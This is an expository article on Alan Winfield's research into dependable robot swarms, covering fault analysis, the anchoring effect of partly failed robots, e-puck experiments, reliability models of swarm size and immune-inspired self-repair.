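# Alan Winfield's work on dependable robot swarms and fault tolerance

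## The 2005 proposal to engineer robot swarms for dependability

Alan Winfield is a British engineer, born in 1956, who trained in telecommunications. In 1992 he took a chair in electronic engineering at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and he co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Before becoming the university's professor of robot ethics, he spent much of the 2000s working on robot swarms and on how an engineer could show that a swarm is safe and reliable enough to use.

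A robot swarm is a group of many simple, usually identical robots that run the same short program and act only on local sensing and communication, with no central controller. Group behaviour, such as travelling together or closing around an object, is called emergent because it arises from the robots' interactions and no robot's program specifies it. The idea comes from social insects such as termites, which build large mounds, and ants, which together carry prey that no single ant could move. Biologists have found no central coordinator in either case.

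Insect colonies are also hard to stop, and researchers expected robot swarms to share this robustness and keep working, perhaps less well, when some robots fail. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, gave four reasons. Another robot can make up for the loss of any one. The swarm has no centre whose destruction would halt the rest. A robot that does only a small part of the job can be simpler than a machine built to do all of it, so less can go wrong with it. And many robots sensing the same surroundings can pick a signal out of the noise better than one. Şahin drew these reasons from insects and the general design of swarms, not from measurements of robots breaking down.

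Winfield began from the same expectation. He wrote with the engineers Christopher Harper and Julien Nembrini in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* that fault tolerance in a swarm in a sense "comes for free", although the paper also describes how a partly failed robot can hold back the others. But users need more than tolerance of broken robots. Even if every robot works perfectly, a swarm might still do something its designers never intended, and then there is no controller to correct it.

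### A swarm held together by radio

Winfield's usual example was a swarm that stays together in open space although no robot has any information about its own position or any other robot's. Nembrini, Winfield and Melhuish introduced it in *Minimalist Coherent Swarming of Wireless Networked Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2002), and Nembrini and Winfield later set out the full algorithm in *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*.

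Each robot has a radio of limited range and shorter-range sensors for avoiding collisions. By default it drives straight ahead. At fixed intervals it broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours, meaning the robots whose broadcasts it currently receives, and compares its current list of neighbours with the previous one. If a neighbour has dropped off the list, the robot counts how many of its remaining neighbours still report a link to the missing one. If that count is at or below a threshold called beta, usually 2 or 3, the robot turns 180 degrees. Otherwise it carries on. When its number of neighbours rises again, it picks a new heading at random, which keeps the swarm from clumping together.

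Suppose robot A loses contact with B, but its neighbours C and D can both still hear B, so the count is two. A turns back if beta is 2, but if beta is 1 it drives on and relies on C and D to keep B connected.

The neighbours' lists matter because a swarm can split if its robots only count their neighbours. Under that simpler rule, a robot turns back whenever its number of neighbours falls below a threshold, alpha. When Nembrini and Winfield simulated it, the swarm was still in one piece at the end of 85% of runs with 20 robots and 66% of runs with 60. It can split in two where a single radio link joins two dense groups. The robots at either end have plenty of neighbours on their own side, so neither turns back when the link breaks. Under the beta rule, a robot that loses such a link finds that none of its other neighbours can hear the lost robot either, and it returns. In simulation, a beta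 of 2 was enough to keep the swarm coherent, by which Nembrini and Winfield mean that no break in the network lasts longer than a set time.

To make the whole swarm travel, each robot is given a sensor that detects whether a beacon, such as a lamp, is in view, but not its direction or distance. Robots block each other's view, so only those on the near side of the swarm sense the beacon. A robot that senses it sets its beta to infinity, so it reacts to every lost link. In the full version it also broadcasts its state, so that its neighbours react to losing it. The robots on the near side therefore bunch up and hardly move, while those behind, still on a low beta, wander more freely and are drawn around the bunch until some of them can sense the beacon. They then block the view of robots that sensed it before, and the cycle repeats slightly closer to the beacon. This movement of a whole swarm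 toward a beacon is called swarm taxis. No robot could do it alone, because no robot can tell where the beacon is. When the swarm arrives, the same attraction combines with collision avoidance to make the robots surround the beacon. Winfield imagined using this to contain a toxic hazard or, at a much smaller scale, harmful cells in the blood.

The design is elegant, but the evidence for it was mixed. Swarm taxis was slow, and even in the best simulated case a robot spent only about a twenty-fifth of its time moving toward the beacon. With 10% noise on motors, sensors and radio together, the swarm could drift away from the beacon. Results with real robots were weaker still. Nembrini and Winfield had at most seven robots, and typically one lost the others after about two minutes. By then the robots had exchanged some 35 messages, compared with 1,000 in a successful simulated run. Nembrini and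 Winfield attributed this largely to the infrared collision sensors, which interfered with each other and made robots swerve around obstacles that were not there. They accepted that they had not definitively shown that the algorithm keeps a real swarm together. An engineer certifying such a swarm would want to know how much of its good behaviour could be proved, and how.

### Two meanings of "swarm engineering"

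In 2005 Winfield, Harper and Nembrini published *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering*, which they had presented at a workshop on swarm robotics the year before. In engineering, dependability is the quality that justifies relying on a system, as passengers rely on railway signalling. Engineers have established procedures for analysing, designing and testing such systems, and Winfield and his co-authors considered whether each one could be applied to a swarm. They called the combination of dependable systems engineering and swarm intelligence "swarm engineering", and presented it as a new concept.

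The term "swarm engineering" predates the 2005 paper. Kazadi had proposed a "formal field" of that name in *Swarm Engineering* (2000), a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology. *Past, Present, and Future of Swarm Robotics* (2021) uses Kazadi's wording to define the term when it traces the term's introduction. Kazadi's adviser, Rodney Goodman, had also supervised Winfield's doctorate in Hull in the early 1980s and had founded a company with him. This connection is not enough to conclude that Winfield borrowed the term, since the 2005 paper's reference list does not include Kazadi's thesis and the two men meant different things by the phrase.

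Kazadi describes swarm engineering as a two-step method for inventing swarms. The engineer first finds a condition that, if the individual robots meet it, guarantees the group will complete its task, and then writes any behaviour that meets the condition. In one of his examples, a swarm must gather scattered pucks into a single pile. The condition is roughly that large piles gain more pucks than they lose and small piles lose more than they gain. He hoped that working in this order would also reduce the danger of unwanted emergent behaviour.

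Winfield uses "swarm engineering" more broadly, to mean the whole discipline of assuring a swarm. The work can begin with a swarm that somebody has already designed by intuition and simulation, as the radio-linked swarm was. Later usage has moved closer to his. The review *Swarm robotics: a review from the swarm engineering perspective* defines the field as systematic procedures for modelling, designing, verifying, operating and maintaining swarms. Kazadi used the term first, but the proposal to hold swarms to the standards of dependable systems was separate from his.

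### Liveness, safety and the three stages of assurance

The 2005 argument depends on two properties, liveness and safety. Liveness means that a system does what it should. Safety, in the formal sense used in these papers, means that it does not do what it should not. Each property needs its own proof because neither implies the other. For example, a robot with a flat battery is safe but has no liveness, and one that reaches its destination by driving through a crowd has liveness without safety.

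Winfield and his co-authors also required the proofs at two levels, for the single robot and for the swarm. For example, a swarm under the alpha rule can split even though every robot follows its program and no component fails. A proof that each robot is correct would not have caught this problem, because the error lies in the relation between the robots' rule and the network it produces.

The authors had most to offer on analysing the single robot. Harper's doctoral research concerned robots for safety-related uses, and he and Winfield had already adapted a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The method is to find a function V of the robot's state that equals zero at the goal and is positive everywhere else, and then show that the robot's control rules make V fall whenever the robot is away from the goal. Under suitable conditions the robot must then end up at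 the goal, much as a ball in a bowl with friction must end up at the bottom. The method doesn't require calculating the robot's path, which makes it attractive. It establishes liveness but gives no assurance about what the robot passes on the way.

The paper proposes proving a swarm safe from one hazard at a time. If it would be dangerous for a swarm to spread too far, for example, a mathematical upper bound on the area it covers would prove that this cannot happen. While the radio-linked swarm's network is connected, N robots with radio range R can stretch at most (N − 1)R from end to end, a bound easily derived from the extreme case of a single chain. But the evidence that the network stays connected came from simulation, so a proof about area would also require a proof of coherence. Nembrini and Winfield did find that the area grew in proportion to the number of robots and shrank as beta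 rose, which is useful to a designer but is a measurement rather than a proof.

Swarms are also hard to represent in design diagrams. Engineers of conventional systems draw data-flow diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and arrows for the information that passes between them, and reviewers check the finished system against the diagram. In a swarm, each robot is a box and each radio link is an arrow, and the links appear and disappear as the robots move. Twenty robots have 190 possible links, each of which may be present or absent. Geometry rules out many of the combinations, but far more remain than anyone could draw. Reviewers can still check the diagram of a single robot, which is fairly small and the same for every robot. But the diagram of the whole system, which provides much of the argument for safety in a conventional project, can show a swarm's links only at one moment.

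Testing has to change too, because no two runs of a swarm are alike. A test cannot require a particular sequence of events, so the criteria for passing must be statistical. For example, the swarm might have to stay coherent in a given proportion of runs, or reach the beacon within a given time on average. In their follow-up, Winfield and colleagues add that the robots often cannot tell when a task is complete, so only an observer can. But testing the swarm also tests every robot in it. An hour's run with 20 robots tests the same control program for 20 robot-hours, though these hours are not independent, since the robots share one environment and react to each other.

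Statistical criteria are demanding, however. Nembrini and Winfield made ten runs for each setting in their coherence experiments, a reasonable number for research. Even if all ten runs succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand by testing alone would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and each change to the program would require a new set. The proposal therefore depended heavily on its analytical side.

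### One function for two proofs

An appendix to the 2005 paper contains a conjecture that would have made the analysis a good deal easier. Since Lyapunov's method proves liveness, perhaps a better choice of V could prove safety along with it. The candidate is a ratio:

V = (distance to the goal) / (distance to the hazard)

V is zero at the goal and grows without limit as the robot nears the hazard. The conjecture is that if the control rules make V fall at all times, the robot must approach the goal and cannot reach the hazard, so a single proof would establish both.

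The safety half is sound, because a robot that starts with a finite V would have to raise it to reach the hazard, which the rule forbids. If the goal and the hazard are a distance D apart and V starts at V₀, the robot can never come closer to the hazard than D/(1 + V₀).

The liveness half is not sound, as a short calculation that is not in the paper shows. If the goal is at 0 on a line and the hazard is at 1, a robot at 1.25 is 1.25 from the goal and 0.25 from the hazard, so V is 5. If the robot then drives away from both to 11, it is 11 from the goal and 10 from the hazard, and V is 1.1. Along the way V equals 1 + 1/(x − 1), where x is the robot's position, so V falls at every step and would keep falling toward 1 however far the robot went. The robot has met the condition throughout, but it is almost nine times as far from its goal as when it started.

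The fault lies in the function V rather than in the use of a line, where the hazard stands between the robot and its goal. The same straight path away from both points also lowers V in a plane, where the robot could have gone round the hazard. To guarantee arrival from any starting point, the usual form of Lyapunov's theorem requires V to grow without limit as the robot gets further from the goal, but this ratio levels off.

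A stronger condition fixes this. If the designer can show that V falls to zero, for instance by shrinking at no less than a fixed percentage per second, then the distance to the goal must also go to zero, and both properties follow. This requires proving more, and it still covers only one robot, one goal and one hazard. Extending it to the radio-linked swarm looks much harder. The robots choose headings at random and the swarm moves toward the beacon only slowly and irregularly, so no natural measure of its distance from the beacon falls at every step. At best the measure falls on average, and proving that would not rule out occasional bad runs, as a safety case must.

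### Whether emergence makes validation harder

The paper's boldest claim is that systems that rely on emergence should in principle be no harder to validate than conventional complex systems. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that some engineers would disagree, and would call a system intrinsically unsuitable where integrity matters if its required behaviour is not coded anywhere.

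The claim has some merit. A robot with a handful of rules is easier to analyse exhaustively than a large control program, and the swarm has no central component whose failure would bring down everything else. Conventional software is also hard to validate. The 2005 paper cites Butler and Finelli on the infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical software, and Littlewood and Thomas on why safety-critical avionics software cannot be adequately validated. If conventional systems cannot be fully validated either, a swarm may be no worse in this respect, but that does little to help anyone who has to approve one.

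An admission in the same paper, that no tools existed for establishing the safety of a swarm, counts against the claim. A proof of safety begins with a list of everything the system must not do, and engineers compile that list for a conventional machine largely by working through its design. The design of a system with emergent behaviour is a poor guide to what the whole will do, as the splitting swarm shows, so even the list is in doubt. Winfield's later work on modelling supports this. In *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots*, Winfield, Liu and colleagues begin by conceding that it is very difficult to model a swarm's behaviour from that of its robots, and they chose the alpha rule for their first model because it was simple.

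The words "in principle" are therefore an important qualification. The claim was plausible for liveness in 2005, since Lyapunov's method covered single robots and other researchers were building mathematical models of swarms. For safety, it expressed confidence in research that nobody had yet done. The authors acknowledged that many of the necessary tools were missing and set out a roadmap for developing them. In their follow-up, they used that roadmap as their plan and went on to analyse hazards, formally specify swarm behaviour and estimate reliability.

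Practical experience has not settled the question either. The 2005 swarm had no real-world application, and twenty years later *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025) still reports no widespread commercial or industrial use of robot swarms, mainly because of a lack of affordable and robust machines. Winfield and his co-authors could not wait for such experience. They started with the part of the roadmap for which conventional engineering already had a method, and asked what happens to the swarm when part of a single robot fails.

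## Which faults in one robot harm the whole swarm

Researchers often called robot swarms robust without testing the claim, and they meant different things by the word. Winfield and Nembrini (2006), in *Safety in numbers*, separated five meanings. A swarm might be called robust because it has no central part, because its robots are simple and so reliable, or because it copes well with noise and an unpredictable environment. Most often, researchers meant that it carries on, perhaps more slowly, when some of its robots fail. In the most demanding sense, it carries on even when a robot fails in a way that hinders the others.

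An engineer can see from the design whether a swarm has a central part and how simple its robots are. The other three claims concern behaviour, so they need evidence. Redundancy, the usual argument for robustness, does not help with the most demanding claim, because a spare robot can replace a missing one but cannot stop a broken one from interfering.

To say that a swarm has failed, an engineer must also know what counts as success, and Winfield and Nembrini gave two reasons why this is hard to define. First, only an observer can judge when the task is complete, because the robots are too simple or see too little to tell. Robots that have gathered scattered pucks into a pile may, if left running, break it up and build another elsewhere, so whether they appear to have succeeded depends on when the observer looks. Second, success is often a matter of degree. When a swarm surrounds a beacon,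 someone has to decide how densely and evenly the robots must be spaced before the beacon counts as contained. Winfield and Nembrini set no such threshold and instead worked out which faults would disrupt each of the swarm's behaviours.

### Six faults and five behaviours

They used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list each way a component can fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole system. Engineers compile the list by brainstorming, because there is no formal procedure for producing it. The list for a swarm is short because the robots share no central equipment, so every internal fault is a fault in some robot, and the robots are identical, so one list covers them all.

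Winfield and Nembrini applied the method to the radio-linked swarm. They listed six faults and considered how each would affect five behaviours if it occurred in one or a few robots.

| Fault | Staying together | Keeping the radio network | Swarm taxis | Avoiding obstacles | Surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | none | none | **anchoring** | **anchoring** | **anchoring** |
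| Communications | stray robot | stray robot | stray robot | stray robot | stray robot |
| Avoidance sensors | none | none | none | collisions | collisions |
| Beacon sensor | none | none | none | none | none |
| Control system | stray robot | stray robot | **anchoring** | **anchoring** | **anchoring** |
| Complete failure | none | none | none | none | none |

Of the 30 combinations, 15 have no effect on the swarm's behaviour and 9 have a minor effect. The other 6 cause anchoring, the only effect that Winfield and Nembrini rated as serious. In anchoring, a robot that cannot move but still signals to the others holds back the swarm.

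A robot whose motors fail can hold back the whole swarm. It stops, or turns on the spot if only one of its two motors has failed, but its radio keeps working. While the swarm stays where it is, the robot does no harm and even helps to maintain the network. When the swarm has to travel, the stranded robot is still broadcasting, so its neighbours still count it as a member. When they lose contact with it, the beta rule, which keeps the swarm together, can make them turn back.

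Complete failure, the most serious fault for a robot, does the swarm the least harm. A robot without power also stops moving, but it stops transmitting too. Its neighbours may turn back once, when it drops off their lists, but each robot compares its list only with the previous one, so they don't keep reacting to the loss. They steer around the dead robot as they would any other obstacle. For the same reason, a second fault can cancel the harm done by the first. If an anchoring robot's radio also failed, the swarm would be free to leave.

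Sensor and communications faults do little harm to the swarm. A robot that loses communications wanders off, and the others avoid it as a moving obstacle, although a stray robot could be a danger in some settings. Healthy robots also avoid a robot whose avoidance sensors have failed, but that robot may hit an obstacle or the beacon. A failed beacon sensor has almost no effect, because swarm taxis depends on a difference in movement between two large groups of robots, and one robot hardly changes either group.

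Control failure was the hardest to assess. The program has only three layers, which drive the robot forward, avoid collisions and return it to the swarm. Winfield and Nembrini thought a faulty robot would most likely get stuck driving forward and soon disappear. To be cautious, they also allowed for a robot that stays put and anchors the swarm. Three of the six serious entries in the table therefore describe a case they considered unlikely.

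The 30 combinations are not equally likely, so having 6 serious ones does not mean a one-in-five chance of serious trouble. Winfield and Nembrini expected the motor drive to be the least reliable part of the robot, so motor failure, the most harmful fault, may also be one of the most common.

The qualitative analysis ranks the faults without measuring how much each one slows the swarm. It also leaves out external hazards such as radio noise, which Nembrini had studied separately. It treats each fault as total, so a robot with failed communications can neither send nor receive, and one with failed motors cannot travel at all. The table omits robots that can send but not receive, or that move at half speed. Such partial faults matter in practice. O'Keeffe (2025) points out in *Anticipating Degradation* that gradual wear of sensors and motors is one of the most common causes of robot failure,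 while research on fault-tolerant swarms has concentrated on sudden faults.

Winfield and Nembrini also assumed that fewer than 5% of the robots in a swarm fail. They called this figure very conservative because their simulated swarms had tolerated more failures. Taken literally, it means the analysis covers even a single failure only in swarms of more than 20 robots. In the simulations, a swarm could sometimes pull itself free of an anchoring robot, an effect they left for further investigation.

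### The test with ten e-pucks

Jan Dyre Bjerknes, who completed a doctorate in Bristol on scaling and fault tolerance in swarms, investigated this with real robots. Bjerknes and Winfield used ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots designed for teaching engineering. They presented their paper, *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, in 2010 and published it in 2013.

The e-pucks ran a modified algorithm, called omega, that uses infrared light instead of radio. Each robot has a ring of eight infrared sensors and flashes 80 times a second, so that the others can distinguish it from background light. It turns away from anything too close. If it hasn't had to do so for 2.5 seconds, it may be drifting away from the others, so it turns toward the swarm's centre, which it estimates from which sensors detect flashing. Swarm taxis again relies on robots blocking each other's view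 of a beacon. Robots that sense the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than those in shadow, and this difference moves the whole swarm toward the beacon. Swarm taxis needs at least five robots.

A robot with dead motors can anchor this swarm too. It keeps flashing, so its neighbours include it when they estimate the swarm's centre and keep turning back toward it. A robot without power does not flash, and the others treat it as an obstacle. The change of hardware merged three separate faults into one, because an e-puck uses the same sensors to avoid collisions, find the swarm and detect the beacon. Bjerknes and Winfield considered it highly unlikely that a robot would lose all eight sensors, and found that sensor failures slowed the swarm but did not stop it from reaching the beacon.

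For the main comparison, they induced either complete failure or motor failure, in one robot or in two at once, and ran each case ten times. They measured the self-repair time, which runs from the failure until the rest of the swarm has moved clear of the failed robot. The baseline is the time the swarm would need to leave a failed robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm. This is more than five minutes, because ten healthy e-pucks advanced only about 12 cm a minute.

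| Case | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s | 1.0 |
| One complete failure | 387 s | 132 s | 1.2 |
| Two complete failures | 453 s | 172 s | 1.4 |
| One partial failure (motors only) | 879 s | 417 s | 2.7 |
| Two partial failures (motors only) | 1,279 s | not given | 3.9 |

The runs were few and varied widely, so chance could account for the whole difference between complete failure and the baseline, but it is a poor explanation for the gap of nearly 500 seconds between one partial failure and one complete failure. The experiment therefore supports the main prediction of the FMEA, using a different algorithm and a different means of communication. It also tests failures in 10% and 20% of the swarm (one or two robots out of ten), which is beyond the range of the original analysis.

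With two partial failures, the swarm reached the beacon in 6 of 10 runs and broke down completely in the other four. A swarm that never gets free has no self-repair time, so the mean of 1,279 seconds presumably covers only the successful runs and understates the harm. Six successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

The self-repair times also leave out the healthy robots that never escaped. In one run, a robot at the front of the swarm lost its motors after about 450 seconds. The last robot to escape got away at about 1,150 seconds, but another healthy robot stayed behind, circling the failed one. When two robots failed, as many as three healthy ones remained with them, even in runs that counted as successes. That would leave half the swarm, five robots, to carry on. Five is the minimum for swarm taxis, so the loss of one more would have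 stopped the swarm.

### How later studies treat failed robots

Later work has shown that a robot that fails completely can still harm the swarm. In *Bugs with Features*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) simulated swarms of 25 to 60 robots that rely on sight alone. Each robot tries to keep a set distance from every neighbour it can see. While it is moving, it cannot easily tell that a neighbour has stopped, because its own movement shifts everything in its view. Healthy robots therefore clustered around stuck ones, and the larger the share of stuck robots, the longer the rest took to settle on a common direction, if they managed it at all. A robot that lost power would cause the same problem in such a swarm, because it would look the same as a stuck one.

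Robots that have failed completely can also get in the way. O'Keeffe notes that shutting down a partly failed robot solves the anchoring problem by making the failure complete. But in simulations of robots fetching items through corridors two metres wide, robots that had shut down sometimes blocked the route entirely. Complete failure is harmless only if the failed robot stops influencing its neighbours and they have room to go around it.

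Some current research still tests only the milder kind of failure. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PhySwarm, a system in which a neural network adjusts how strongly each robot heads for its goals, how widely it spaces itself from others and when it changes role. Jin, Zhang and colleagues list fault tolerance among the advantages of swarms. To test it, they made simulated robots fail during three tasks and did not retrain the network.

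The remaining robots coped fairly well. Robots carrying food to a nest continued to deliver it, but more slowly. A swarm travelling in formation through a corridor temporarily lost its shape. In a search-and-rescue task, the chain of robots relaying messages between the base and the target weakened but did not break.

Jin and colleagues use "partial robot failures" to mean the failure of some robots in the swarm, rather than parts of a single robot. A failed robot in their tests no longer contributes to movement, roles or the task, which corresponds to complete failure in Winfield's terms. None of the fault tests they describe includes a robot whose motors fail but which still influences its neighbours. They present the tests as representative and do not claim to cover the worst case. They also ran PhySwarm on eight real e-pucks, but only to check that its normal behaviour carried over from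 simulation.

PhySwarm could well be vulnerable to anchoring. In the formation task, each robot steers partly by the centre of the group around it. If a robot got stuck and its neighbours still counted it as part of the group, it would pull that centre backwards, much as a stranded e-puck does by continuing to flash.

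## Why larger swarms can be less reliable, and proposed remedies

A swarm of 100 robots has more spares than a swarm of 10, but it also has more robots that could lose their motors and anchor the rest. Winfield and his colleagues used reliability models to work out which effect matters more as a swarm grows. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period, and a reliability model calculates it from the reliability of the system's parts.

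### The first models

The simplest model treats the robots as parallel parts, any one of which can keep the system going. If each of N robots fails with probability p, independently of the others, the swarm's reliability is:

R = 1 − p^N

If ten robots each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion. Winfield and Nembrini set out this model in 2006 and rejected it, because a swarm needs more than one surviving robot to work. They also considered the load-sharing model that suits a four-engined aircraft, in which losing one engine puts more strain on the other three. In the radio-linked swarm, however, losing a robot gives the others no extra work, although they may have to run for longer.

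Their third model took account of anchoring. Each robot is either working, stranded by motor failure (with probability p1) or completely dead (with probability p6):

R = (1 − p1)^N − p6^N

The first term is the probability that no robot has lost its motors. It includes the case in which every robot is dead, so the second term subtracts that case. Adding robots makes it less likely that all of them die but more likely that at least one becomes an anchor. With p1 = 0.001 and p6 = 0.1, R is 0.90 for a single robot, peaks at 0.996 between 3 and 4 robots, and falls back to 0.90 at 100.

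Winfield and Nembrini warned against taking this optimum literally, and the formula is wrong in two ways. It counts one anchoring robot as the failure of the whole swarm, although in every run ten e-pucks freed themselves from such a robot. It also counts one working robot among 99 dead ones as a success, the same mistake that ruled out the parallel model.

### The k-out-of-N model

A k-out-of-N model avoids both mistakes, because a system of N parts works as long as at least k of them work. Winfield and Nembrini had suggested it for future research but did not know how to choose k. By 2010 Bjerknes and Winfield had the e-puck experiments to guide them. Their formula is:

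R = the sum, for i from k to N, of C(N, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(N − i)

Here r is the probability that one robot is still working after time t, and C(N, i) is the number of ways of choosing i robots from N. Each term is therefore the probability that exactly i robots are still working. Bjerknes and Winfield took r to be e^(−t/MTBF), where MTBF (mean time before failure) is the average time a robot works before it fails. They set the MTBF at eight hours, a figure from Carlson and Murphy, who had tracked 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years. Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that e-pucks failed more often, because of the design of the battery connector, but had no systematic data.

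Swarm taxis needs five e-pucks, so they first set k at 5 for a swarm of 10. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.995 after 100 minutes, 0.92 after 200 minutes and 0.29 after eight hours. In the first 100 minutes the swarm would travel only about 12 metres.

If k stayed at 5, adding robots would always help. But this version leaves out self-repair time. Bjerknes had found that the swarm's speed falls in proportion to 1/√N, while its diameter grows in proportion to √N. A robot can fail anywhere in the swarm, so on average the others must travel half the diameter to leave it behind. If speed is C/√N and diameter is D√N, then:

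self-repair time = (D√N / 2) ÷ (C/√N) = (D/2C) × N

A swarm twice as large therefore takes twice as long to escape a robot with failed motors. One such robot held up ten e-pucks for 879 seconds on average, or 87.9 seconds per robot. Bjerknes and Winfield set k at 90% of N because the ten e-pucks always escaped one failed robot but often failed to escape two.

The model then gives the probability that no more than 10% of the robots fail during one self-repair time. A swarm of 40 needs 3,516 seconds, nearly an hour, to get clear. With an MTBF of eight hours, about 4.6 of its robots can be expected to fail in that time. The swarm can afford to lose four, so its reliability is only about 0.5. The same formulas give these values for other sizes:

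| Robots | Self-repair time | Expected failures (MTBF 8 h) | Failures allowed | Reliability (MTBF 8 h) | Reliability (MTBF 24 h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 879 s | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 20 | 1,758 s | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 3,516 s | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 70 | 6,153 s | 13.5 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 8,790 s | 26.3 | 10 | below 0.001 | 0.63 |

Expected failures grow roughly with the square of the swarm's size, because a larger swarm has more robots that can fail and gives them more time to do so. The number of failures it can tolerate grows only in proportion to its size. With a mean time between failures of eight hours, expected failures exceed the number the swarm can tolerate at about 35 robots.

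More reliable robots raise this limit. Bjerknes and Winfield reported that increasing the MTBF from 8 to 24 hours raises the swarm size at which reliability is 0.9 from 20 robots to 70. They described the MTBF increase as four-fold, but it is threefold.

### How far the result applies

The model's numbers are pessimistic because it treats every failure as a motor failure, the worst kind. If every failure instead disabled the whole robot, the e-puck results would suggest 38.7 seconds per robot and a tolerance of at least 20%, since the swarm always recovered from two dead robots in ten. On those figures, expected failures would not exceed what the swarm could tolerate until it had about 165 robots. A real swarm would suffer a mixture of faults, so its limit would probably lie between these two extremes.

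The 87.9 seconds and the 10% tolerance both come from swarms of ten robots. Applying them to 100 robots assumes that an anchor slows a large swarm by the same factor as a small one. A large swarm might pull away from an anchor more easily, or it might leave more healthy robots behind. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledged that they had evidence only for swarms of up to ten robots and that they had assumed the swarm stays circular as it grows.

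The reliability figures also cover different lengths of time, about 15 minutes for 10 robots and almost two and a half hours for 100. This difference explains only part of the contrast. If a swarm of 10 returned to full strength after each self-repair, it would have about a 70% chance of surviving ten such periods in a row, while a swarm of 100 would have almost no chance of surviving the same total time.

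Bjerknes and Winfield limited their general claim to teamwork, meaning tasks that robots can do only by interacting. They excluded parallel work, in which any robot could do the job alone and extra robots only speed it up. They expected the result to apply to any swarm in which failures can start to outpace self-repair. Even if that was wrong, they argued, a single counterexample refutes the assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default. The argument is sound against that assumption, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. In *Improved Swarm Engineering* (2020), Harwell and Gini make only the narrower claim that larger swarms can be less robust, citing this work as evidence.

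In *Swarm Performance Indicators*, Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023) later found a different limit on swarm size. They simulated robots fetching requested items in a warehouse ten metres square. With no faults, the number of items delivered in 500 seconds rose from 9 with 5 robots to 74 with 100, then fell to 69 with 150. The floor area stayed the same, so crowding is the likely cause. They then introduced four kinds of partial failure into a swarm of 25. Three kinds made little difference, even with three faulty robots. The fourth left robots unable to deliver items, and because the swarm had to deliver items in order, one missing item could block the rest. Two such robots cut deliveries from 39 to 15. Partial failure can therefore severely disrupt a swarm in which each robot carries its own load, although this test did not examine whether the damage grows with swarm size.

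*Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) also reports that failures can cancel the advantage of having more robots. In its simulations of robots covering an area, a single robot eventually outperforms every larger group. But this result follows largely from assuming that robots fail more often in larger groups, because dividing fixed resources among more robots makes each one smaller. In these simulations, a lone robot never fails. Bjerknes and Winfield gave every robot the same failure rate regardless of swarm size, so their result does not depend on such an assumption.

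### Winfield's change of view

Despite their findings on anchoring, Winfield and Nembrini concluded in 2006 that swarms deserve to be called robust and that their fault tolerance "comes for free". They also suggested that robots might one day identify partly failed neighbours and isolate them.

Winfield was still enthusiastic in his 2008 blog post *Swarm Tolerance to Failure*. He described a film of ten e-pucks in which two lost their motors and the other eight eventually overcame the anchoring. He called 20% a massive failure rate and said the experiment demonstrated a very high level of fault tolerance. But the film showed only one run, and the swarm did not always escape. The 2010 paper describes a 2008 film with the same faults, probably the same film, in which two healthy robots remained trapped and only six reached the beacon.

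By November 2010 Winfield had changed his emphasis. After presenting the scaling result at a conference, he wrote in *Why large robot swarms (and maybe also multi-cellular life) need immune systems* (2010) that it was "seriously incorrect" to assume that a swarm that works with 10 robots will work just as well with 10,000. He added that swarms of as few as 100 would almost certainly not work without an active immune system. The model supports that figure if the robots have an MTBF of eight hours, but with an MTBF of 24 hours it gives 100 robots a reliability of 0.63.

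Winfield had known since 2006 that one robot could anchor a swarm. The new finding was that self-repair time grows with swarm size, so adding robots, the usual way to make a swarm more robust, could make the problem worse.

He thought the same reasoning might explain why animals have immune systems. A cell can also fail partially, surviving but harming its neighbours, and if every cell has the same small chance of doing so, an animal with millions of cells is bound to contain some. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't explain immune systems by itself, because whether an animal needs one also depends on how much damage each faulty cell can do.

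### An immune response for robots

An immune response is a form of active fault tolerance, in which robots detect faulty neighbours and respond to them. Bjerknes and Winfield pointed to a system by Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, inspired by the synchronised flashing of fireflies, in which robots detect failed robots and physically remove them. Bjerknes and Winfield expected partial failures to be much harder to detect and isolate.

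A reader of Winfield's 2010 post suggested that robots could signal when they were faulty. Winfield replied that the signalling mechanism could also fail. He thought the only robust solution was for robots to watch each other, learn what normal behaviour looks like and notice when a neighbour departs from it.

The first remedy Winfield helped develop nevertheless relied on distress signals. *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016), by Timmis, Ismail and colleagues including Bjerknes and Winfield, extended the e-pucks' omega algorithm. The team studied a robot whose battery is too low to drive its motors but can still power its signals. An anchor could realistically form this way. When the team let four real e-pucks run down, the lights kept signalling for 26 to 30 minutes after the wheels had stopped.

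They modelled the response on a granuloma, a structure in which immune cells surround infected cells and separate them from healthy tissue. A robot with a low battery broadcasts its position and the energy it needs to robots within a set radius. Those robots share their own positions and energy levels, and the nearest one able to help comes alongside. If that robot can't spare enough energy, the faulty one keeps requesting help until it has enough donors. The donors surround the faulty robot and transfer energy to it. Meanwhile, the whole group shows a green light, and the other robots treat the group as an obstacle and carry on towards the beacon, which prevents the faulty robot from anchoring the swarm.

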